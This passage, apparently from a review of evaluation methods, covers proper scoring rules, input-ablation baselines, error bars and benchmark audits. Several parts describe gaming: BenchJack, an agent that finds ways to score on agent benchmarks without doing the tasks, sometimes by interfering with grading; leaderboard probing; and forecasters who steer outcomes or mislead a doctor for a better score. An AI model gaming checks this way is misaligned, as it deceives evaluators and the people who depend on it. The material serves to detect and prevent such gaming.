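Mejia and colleagues also found why the mean scored so well on a popular correlation measure. The measure compares predicted and observed changes relative to untreated control cells. If the controls differ from all the treated cells in the same way, the mean gets that shared difference right. Suppose the shared difference shifts four genes by 5, −5, 5 and −5, and a particular perturbation adds 1, 1, −1 and −1. The observed changes are then 6, −4, 4 and −6. The shared shift alone has a correlation of 0.98 with these changes, although it contains no information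 specific to that perturbation.

In 10,000 simulated data sets, the mean's score on this measure rose with the size of the shared difference (a correlation of 0.54) and fell with the number of control cells (−0.48). The second result makes sense because an average over only a few control cells is noisy, and that noise shifts every comparison in the same direction. Simulated data help here because the evaluator can vary one property at a time.

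A graded test shows whether a metric responds to information. *AmbiModBench* (2026) starts from the average response to all 490 perturbations and mixes in a growing share of a real repeat measurement. A useful score should improve as the share grows. The study also tests the scores on predictions whose values have been assigned to the wrong genes. Two of the scores can't detect this scrambling because they compare only the overall spread of values and ignore which gene each belongs to.

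### Hiding or shuffling the input

A predictor can also do well because the questions give away the answers. The evaluator can check for this by removing the part of the input that the task is supposed to require.

The classic case is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the Stanford data set SNLI. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple text classifier on those hypotheses alone, and it did far better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this kind of test on ten data sets and recommended that future reports on data sets include it.

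In a later experiment, reported in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a model got 88.3% right on SNLI when given both sentences and 69.4% when given only the hypothesis. Random guessing among three labels gets about 33%, so the hypothesis alone accounted for about two thirds of the model's improvement over guessing. Single words predict many of the labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of a contradiction.

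Replacing the crowd workers with language models didn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis reached high accuracy on data written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models' sentences seem to share patterns.

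Benchmarks with images have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy, often while describing images they had never received.

That percentage is partly due to chance, because a model that guesses without the images still gets some questions right. Suppose a model gets 60% right with images and 45% without them on a test with four options per question. Without images, it keeps 75% of its accuracy, but only 57% of its improvement over the 25% expected from guessing.

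Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A test that only prompts an existing model would miss some of the patterns that training can find.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they omitted the image without comment. An evaluator who uses only the first prompt will therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the questions alone.

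Averages over many subjects can also hide large differences between them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of questions across ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That count depends heavily on chance, since five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. The gain in accuracy from adding the image is easier to interpret, and it ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across domains. The paper also shows that if the image adds little information beyond the question, a model that ignores images has almost the lowest possible training loss. Such questions can therefore teach a model to ignore images when used for training, as well as fail to reveal the problem when used for testing.

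Shuffling is an alternative for models that can't run without an input. The evaluator pairs each question with another case's image, or gives each patient another patient's forecast. In the earlier example with true risks of 0.1 and 0.7, shuffling the forecasts worsens the Brier score from 0.13 to 0.29 and lowers the AUC from 0.82 to 0.5. A constant forecast scores the same before and after. If shuffling barely changes a good model's score, that score doesn't come from matching forecasts to cases. Interval stability is a check for a related problem, done by rerunning a method on the same input.

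If a model achieves high accuracy without the input, other models could have scored well by ignoring it too, but this doesn't show that every high-scoring model did. Low accuracy without the input is only weak evidence that the input is needed, because a stronger model might find patterns that the tested one missed.

### Error bars on the gap

Even after a metric passes these tests, the evaluator has to check whether a difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0%. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) warns that an average score over a small set of forecasts is usually very uncertain.

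The error bar belongs on the gap between two predictors, calculated from their differences on the same cases. Suppose agent A passes 310 of 500 tasks and agent B passes 295, a gap of 3 percentage points. If one treats the two results as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is 3.1 points. But the agents attempted the same tasks and agreed on most of them. If only A passed 40 tasks and only B passed 25, the standard error is

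√(40 + 25 − 15²/500)/500 = 1.6 points.

The 95% interval for the gap then runs from just below 0 to about 6 points, so A is probably better, but the evidence is not conclusive.

Repeating the runs reduces the randomness in a model's behaviour, but it doesn't make up for a small set of tasks. If an agent passes 35% of 50 tasks, and two thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs, a single run has a standard error of 6.7 points. Ten runs on the same 50 tasks would reduce it only to 5.6, while a single run on 500 tasks would reduce it to 2.1.

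The same arithmetic applies to τ-bench's airline tasks, where the idle agent beat one based on GPT-4o by 3 percentage points. With about 50 tasks, that gap could easily be due to chance. The idle agent's own score is not, however, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time.

Error bars assume that the cases are independent, but a thousand questions that all depend on one election provide little more evidence than one question. Error bars also don't show whether the metric is proper.

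### Checklists and audits

Several groups have turned such tests into checklists. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist of Zhu and colleagues covers task validity (whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the intended skill), outcome validity (whether a passing grade means that the agent completed the task), and reporting. The checklist also recommends a program that solves each task automatically, to show that the task is possible.

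In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list 30 yes/no questions, including whether a benchmark's designers ran an agent that returns empty responses on every task. They also built BenchJack, a coding agent that searches a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used another agent to look for faulty instructions, environments and grading in individual tasks.

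| Audit | What it examined | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) | 10 agent benchmarks | Flaws in task validity in 7, in outcome validity in 7, and in reporting in all 10 |
| BenchJack (2026) | 10 agent benchmarks | Near-perfect scores without solving a task on 9; 219 separate flaws |
| Auto Benchmark Audit (2026) | 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks | A major issue in 25.7% of tasks, and only minor issues in another 15.1% |

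BenchJack's results show what an attacker who has studied the benchmark's code could do. They don't measure how often models cheat in normal use. But searching for hacks in advance has an advantage over monitors that read agents' records, because the monitors can find one only after it has happened.

After one round of fixes to the benchmarks, the original exploits almost stopped working. But a second BenchJack search found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. On those four, repeated fixing and searching brought the share below 10%, and within three rounds BenchJack found no exploitable tasks in WebArena or OSWorld. On most of the others, patching the code wasn't enough, because the design let the agent interfere with its own grading.

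The 25.7% from the task audit is somewhat uncertain because a language model made the judgements. On Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor found 14 of 21 issues the maintainers had fixed independently, and 58% of its findings matched their list. Some of the other findings were real issues the maintainers had missed, so the true precision is probably higher than 58%. On a science benchmark with a list of known issues, 41% of the findings matched. The task audit's rate also varied between fields, from 13.2% of tasks in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

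Many of these faults lower scores. When the auditors removed the problem tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), seven recorded failures, or 4.7%, came from broken tasks, some of which sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. Testing with degenerate predictors can't reveal these faults, so an evaluator also needs to check that the grader accepts correct solutions.

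Some developers have acted on the audits. τ-Bench Verified corrects dozens of invalid tasks in the original, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). *Automating ML for Science* (2026) assesses its new benchmark against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The benchmark denies agents access to the test set, uses a separate agent to compute the scores, and reports the variation between runs. It also compares agents with a baseline that only tunes a model's settings. The paper lists the lack of a human baseline as the benchmark's main gap.

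*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) argues that a benchmark that passes today may fail later, because better agents can exploit weaknesses that were harmless when it came out. Its approach is to audit agents' records again after every fix and check whether the fix removed the leaked information or only blocked the route one agent had used to reach it.

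## Replacing or repairing the metric

When a test shows that a metric rewards false reports, the simplest remedy is to switch to a score already proved proper. The choice of score depends on what the forecasters submit.

| What the forecaster submits | Suitable scores | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A probability for a yes/no event | Brier score, log score | The true probability |
| A full distribution for a number | Continuous ranked probability score, log score | The true distribution |
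| Quantiles, or an interval between two of them | Pinball loss, interval score | The true quantiles |
| A single number | Squared error | The mean |
| A single number | Absolute error | The median |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as rainfall. A forecast distribution gives a probability to every event of the form "at most x millimetres will fall". The CRPS takes the Brier score for each of these events and adds them up over all values of x:

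CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, y is the observed outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives 2 mm and 6 mm of rain a 50% chance each, and 3 mm falls. For every x between 2 and 6, F(x) is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Integrating this over the 4 mm range gives a CRPS of 1 mm. Someone who forecast 7 mm with certainty would score 4 mm, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology and is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

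For quantile forecasts, the pinball loss penalizes outcomes above and below the forecast at different rates. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.2 for each unit by which the outcome falls short. Averaging this loss over all quantile levels and doubling it gives the CRPS.

### Single numbers

A single-number forecast can be a mean, a median or some other summary, and each summary needs its own score. Suppose a repair will cost nothing with probability 0.6, $10 with probability 0.3 and $100 with probability 0.1. The median cost is $0, the 80% quantile is $10 and the mean is $13.

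| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected pinball loss at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,030 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 870 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 13 | 861 | 17.4 | 8.7 |

Expected absolute error is lowest when a forecaster reports the median, and expected squared error is lowest when they report the mean. Suppose a contest asks for the expected cost but ranks people by absolute error. If more than half of the costs are zero and the rest are positive, a program that always prints 0 will on average beat someone who reports the true mean. The organisers could keep absolute error and ask for the median, or keep the question and switch to squared error.

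*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) cites a 2011 paper in which Tilmann Gneiting argued that it makes little sense to ask for "some" point forecast and then evaluate it with "some" score. Forecasters need to know in advance either the score or the quantity to forecast. Some quantities, such as the shortest 90% interval, have no matching score.

### Properization

An evaluator who wants to keep an existing rule can sometimes repair it by properization. Let S be the old rule, with lower scores better. For a forecaster who believes P, let P* be the report that has the best expected score under S. The new rule converts every submission in this way before scoring it:

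S*(P, y) = S(P*, y).

The evaluator converts each forecast into the report that would have the best expected score under the old rule if the forecast were correct, then scores that report. An honest forecaster therefore gets the best expected score that the old rule allows for her beliefs. If she submits a different forecast, the converted report can't do better for her and may do worse. So the new rule is proper, as Brehmer and Gneiting prove for every rule that has a best report for each belief.

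The mean-probability score from the previous section can be written as a penalty of 1 minus the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain does best by reporting 1, so the evaluator converts 0.7 to 1 before scoring. The penalty is then 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. Forecasts above one half all become 1, and those below become 0. This gives the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. It no longer rewards exaggeration, but it also doesn't reward a forecaster for distinguishing a 51% chance from a 99% chance.

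Other rules lose nothing. Suppose the penalty is the cube of the absolute error, |p − y|³. This rule is also improper, but it rewards caution. At a true probability of 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.122, and a report of 0.604 has the minimum, 0.110. In general, the best report for a probability q is

1/(1 + √((1 − q)/q)).

Each q has a different best report, so this formula converts different forecasts into different reports, and the repaired rule is strictly proper. Brehmer and Gneiting derive the formula for any power above 1 while repairing scores that resemble the CRPS.

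Properization could also have repaired the multibin log score that the CDC used for influenza forecasts. The CDC could have run Bracher's optimisation, which does the necessary conversion, on every submission. But each team would then have been scored on a spiky forecast it never made. Many beliefs would also lead to the same converted forecast, so the repaired rule would not be strictly proper. Switching to the ordinary log score was simpler and better.

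### Scoring only the cases that matter

A more common alteration is to give extra weight to important outcomes. Suppose the chances of a dry day, light rain and heavy rain are 60%, 30% and 10%, and an evaluator multiplies the log score by five on days with heavy rain. Forecasters then get the best expected score by reporting probabilities proportional to weight times true probability, which are 43%, 21% and 36%.

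The extreme version is to evaluate forecasts only on days when it rained heavily. A program that forecasts heavy rain with certainty every day gets a perfect score. Properization can't fix this, because the evaluator has discarded the days without heavy rain. It would convert every forecast to "heavy rain" and give everyone the same perfect score.

The repair works when all outcomes have positive weights. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, for the log score, it yields the conditional likelihood score, which other researchers had already proposed. An evaluator can also use weights that don't depend on the outcome. The weighted CRPS, which Landsgesell and colleagues use, gives more weight to the pinball loss at high or low quantile levels, with the same weights every day, and it remains proper.

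### Rules that have no best report

Properization fails when a rule has no best report. In the sea-level pressure example, the linear score was the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. A narrower spike at the most likely pressure always scores better, so there is no best report to convert the forecast to. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the probability score has the same problem.

Limiting the permitted forecasts sometimes solves this problem. One rule mentioned earlier divides the squared error of the forecast's mean by the forecast's variance, so a larger stated variance always improves the score. If the organisers cap the variance, the best forecast uses the maximum variance allowed, and properization leads back to ordinary squared error.

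For the linear score, a different repair works better. The quadratic score is

∫ p(x)² dx − 2p(y),

where p is the height of the forecast curve and lower is better. The second term rewards height at the outcome, as the linear score does. The first charges for concentration, and halving the width of a bell curve doubles it. With this charge the score is strictly proper. The spherical score, p(y)/√(∫ p(x)² dx), achieves the same by division, with higher scores better.

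### When proper scores disagree

Strictly proper scores all rank the true distribution first, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Hailiang Du gives an example in which the outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right centre, but one is too wide by some factor and the other is too narrow by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the expected scores are as follows.

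| Forecast's standard deviation | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Quadratic score (lower is better) | Spherical score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (true) | −1.42 | 0.564 | −0.282 | 0.531 |
| 2 | −1.74 | 0.656 | −0.216 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | −2.23 | 0.610 | −0.149 | 0.475 |

The wide forecast wins on the log and quadratic scores, the narrow one wins on the CRPS, and they tie on the spherical score.

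The log score and the CRPS measure distance from the truth differently. The log score heavily penalizes a forecast that is too narrow when outcomes fall in its tails. The CRPS compares cumulative probabilities, and by that measure the wide forecast is further off. Which error is worse depends on the use. The narrow forecast is more dangerous for an insurer that must survive rare losses, while someone who orders stock every day may lose more money with the wide one.

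### Should a score look only at what happened?

Du argues for always including the log score because it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For continuous quantities, every smooth, proper, local score is equivalent to the log score. The CRPS is non-local because it also depends on how the forecast spread its probability over outcomes that didn't happen.

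Du's main example compares two forecasts with the same two-humped shape but different centres. In a version with simple numbers, forecast A gives equal chances to two temperature ranges, −5 to −3 degrees and 3 to 5 degrees. Forecast B does the same for −1 to 1 and 7 to 9. The temperature turns out to be 0. B gave a 50% chance to temperatures within a degree of that value, and A gave them no chance. Yet A has the better CRPS, 1.83 against 2.08.

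This happens because 0 is the median of A's distribution, and a forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, even if it gave that outcome zero probability. B loses because it put half its probability around 8 degrees. Du points out that tuning can go wrong in the same way. If temperatures always fall near 0 and a developer can only slide a two-humped forecast left or right, tuning on the CRPS puts 0 in the gap between the humps, whereas tuning on the log score puts one of the humps at 0.

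The example is consistent with the CRPS being proper. If the temperature follows B's distribution, B has an expected CRPS of 2.17 and A has 3.83. A wins only on some days, or when the true distribution resembles neither forecast. The second case isn't unusual, because real forecasts are usually wrong in some way. The result is also less absurd if the user cares about how far a forecast is from the outcome. When the temperature is 0, all of A's probability is about 4 degrees off, while half of B's is about 8 degrees off.

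Du's other arguments are about interpretation. If one system's log score is better by 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2), it typically gave twice as much probability to what happened. This difference stays the same when the forecast is converted from one scale to another, but a difference in CRPS can change. In an example with two forecasts of wind speed, one has the better CRPS if the observed speed is below 11.5, and the other if it is above. Wind power depends on the cube of speed, and when the speeds are cubed, the switch comes at a speed of about 11.9. Between those two speeds, which forecast scores better depends on whether the evaluator scores speed or power. This dependence may be an advantage for a grid operator whose losses are proportional to errors in power, since large errors at high speeds should count for more.

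The argument against the log score is that it penalizes confident errors too heavily. If a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, the penalty is infinite, and no number of good forecasts can offset it. The penalty for a tiny nonzero probability can still dominate an average. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a billion, and the event happens. With natural logarithms, the second model scores 13.8 points worse on that case. If it is better by 0.01 points per case otherwise, it needs about 1,400 more cases to catch up.

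Du replies that forecasters should assign zero probability only to outcomes they consider impossible, and adds that an insurer who believed a zero would have to provide cover for free. This is persuasive for a flood defence or a nuclear plant, but less so for a benchmark where zeros come from rounding or a finite set of simulations, because the ranking may then depend mostly on who remembered to add a small constant. Organisers can require a minimum probability for each outcome in every submission. This keeps the penalty finite, and forecasters whose beliefs satisfy the minimum still get their best expected score by reporting those beliefs. Reporting the CRPS and the log score together also shows whether a poor result comes from a few extreme misses or many ordinary ones.

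### How much rankings change in practice

Landsgesell and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters for models that predict one column of a table from the others. Some, such as TabPFN, were trained on many tables and need no further training for a new one. Many predict full distributions, but the researchers note that the leading benchmarks score them almost entirely on single-number predictions.

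ScoringBench covers 101 data sets, and its September 2026 snapshot ranks 51 models, including several variants of the same model. For each score, it ranks the models within each data set and then averages the ranks. It finds that the order changes with the score, and gives TabPFN-2.6 as an example of a model whose position changes. It also cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which the correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15.

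The top models on ScoringBench, though, are too close to rank reliably. On the CRPS, the two leaders have average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73, and the third has 11.08. Under the benchmark's significance test, two models' average ranks must differ by about eight before the gap is unlikely to be chance. A different leader under another score would therefore be weak evidence that the scores measure quality differently.

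Larger gaps are more informative. XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree model, has an average rank of 39.0 on the CRPS. Its gap to the leader still has a "negligible" effect size, but this effect size is relative to the variation in scores between data sets, which is large.

The benchmark's proper scores also show that a popular add-on, conformal prediction, can make a model's predictions worse. TabICLv2, which was trained on a version of the CRPS, has an average rank of 14.1. Wrapping it in a conformal method worsened its average rank to 32.0 and didn't improve its interval score. If a model already produces good distributions, the wrapping can remove detail from them.

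### Rules around the metric

Landsgesell and colleagues recommend reporting several proper scores. This helps readers with different needs, but it also gives developers more chances to pick a flattering one. ScoringBench lists 44 measures. Contest organisers should therefore name the main score before anyone submits and treat the rest as supplementary. The same applies to the processing steps before scoring, as in the earlier comparison of survival models.

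**Hidden test sets.** Keeping the answers secret prevents developers from copying them into a program. In the Quran experiment, the Codex programs no longer contained memorised answers after the researchers set aside hidden recordings, although their other changes may have helped.

Limiting the number of submissions helps because even a secret test set leaks information through its scores. Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes/no answers, half of them "yes", and a contestant submits 100 lists of random guesses. The best list will typically get about 54% right. The contestant can do better by flipping every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote over all 100. Each list now agrees with the answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. It gets about 60% right, although the contestant knows nothing about the task. With 500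 lists, it gets about 71%.

A cap on submissions limits this directly. The Ladder algorithm, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, instead limits what each submission reveals. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the contestant starts at 50% and the step is 2 percentage points. About one random list in ten reaches 52%, one in 175 reaches 54%, and one in 13,500 reaches 56%, so most submissions reveal almost nothing that could help with a vote. But a real improvement of one point doesn't show either.

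Organisers can permanently keep a few degenerate predictors on the leaderboard and rescore them whenever the grading changes. If τ-bench had listed an agent that does nothing, everyone would have seen it rank above the GPT-4o agent on the airline tasks. Such entries take very little compute to run. They don't fix the metric, but they show what score is possible without any skill. ScoringBench's public version history is a related safeguard that lets anyone see what changed and when.

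For yes/no forecasts, the organisers can publish the miscalibration and discrimination parts of the Brier score alongside the main score. For full distributions, Landsgesell and colleagues report sharpness, which is the average standard deviation of the forecasts, and the probability integral transform, which is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, the transform's values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

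Neither calibration nor sharpness should decide the ranking. A program that gives the same historical distribution for every case can pass the calibration check, and one that always names a single number gets the best possible sharpness, 0. Landsgesell and colleagues say that such diagnostics are not proper scores and should be reported alongside scores that are.

### What a proper score can't fix

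A proper score gives forecasters an incentive to report their honest beliefs about the scored outcome, but it doesn't measure how they formed those beliefs. Suppose one model has an average Brier score of 0.19 on questions it has never been exposed to, and another would have 0.20. If the second has already been exposed to the answers to a tenth of the questions, it scores 0 on those and 0.18 overall, so it beats the first model without misreporting its beliefs.

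The scored outcome may also be the wrong one. Suppose a hospital wants to assign an extra nurse to the patients most likely to become seriously ill within a month, but its records show only who came back to the same hospital. A frail patient has a 20% chance of returning and a 30% chance of dying at home. A sturdier patient has a 25% chance of returning and almost no chance of dying. Honest forecasts of return are 0.20 and 0.25, so a hospital that relied on them would assign the nurse to the sturdier patient, even though the frail one is at greater risk. With a better model of returns, the hospital would make this mistake more consistently.

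Selective answering is easier to fix. A platform can enter a default forecast, such as the base rate, for every question that someone skips, and then average scores over all the questions. Skipping then counts as reporting the default, which under a proper score never has a better expected result than an honest forecast.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Proofs of propriety assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but published forecasts sometimes do. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and an election poll can persuade people not to vote. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what proper scores reward in such cases.

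Suppose that if a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. Only one forecast is then accurate, namely 0.5, because it leads to a probability of exactly 0.5. Its expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 0, the probability falls to 0.1 and her expected score is 0.10. Saying 1 raises the probability to 0.9 and also has an expected score of 0.10. The full formula is

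expected Brier score = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p),

which is highest, and therefore worst, at p = 0.5. So the only accurate forecast is the worst one she could make. Extreme outcomes are easier to predict, and she can bring one about.

The effect is much smaller when forecasts have little influence. If a forecast of p makes the probability of the event 0.6 + 0.1p, the accurate forecast is 0.667. The best report under the Brier score is 0.688, which leads to a probability of 0.669, so the forecast is off by less than 2 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general limit on this error, which grows with how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. They also prove that, when the response is smooth and in a sense random, an accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the best expected score.

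For yes/no events, an exponential score can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. Under this score, the expected reward for an honest forecast p is proportional to e^(Kp), where the evaluator chooses K. If the probability of the event changes by at most L for each unit change in the forecast, the report with the highest expected reward is off by at most L/K.

But a forecaster can be nearly accurate and still steer the outcome. In the bank example, L is 0.8. With K = 10, the best report is 0.9, which raises the chance of failure to 0.82. That forecast is off by only 8 points, but it makes the bank much more likely to fail than the accurate forecast of 0.5 would. To bring the best report down to 0.55, the evaluator would need K = 80. The score would then penalize a 10-point overstatement e^72 times as heavily when the true chance is 90% as when it is 0, a factor with 32 digits. The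 proofs by Oesterheld and colleagues indicate that any score with such a guarantee must have a similar imbalance.

The problem gets worse when someone uses the forecasts to choose an action. Suppose a doctor asks for the chance of survival under each of two treatments and picks the higher one. The true chances are 60% and 10%. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to the first treatment and expects a Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that the first has only a 5% chance, the doctor picks the second, and the forecaster expects a better score of 0.09. The doctor never tries the first treatment, so nobody discovers the lie.

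*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces this problem to Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't rely on a single forecaster's conditional predictions to choose the best action. Later researchers found that the decision maker can get honest forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen at random, but few doctors would want to use a treatment they believe is worse. Another solution is to let the forecaster choose the action and pay him according to how well it turns out.

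*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum competition between predictors, in which each one's reward is its own score minus its rival's. Steering towards an easily predicted outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. This reasoning works best when the rivals are about equally well informed. A predictor with better information about one treatment could still gain by steering a doctor towards it.
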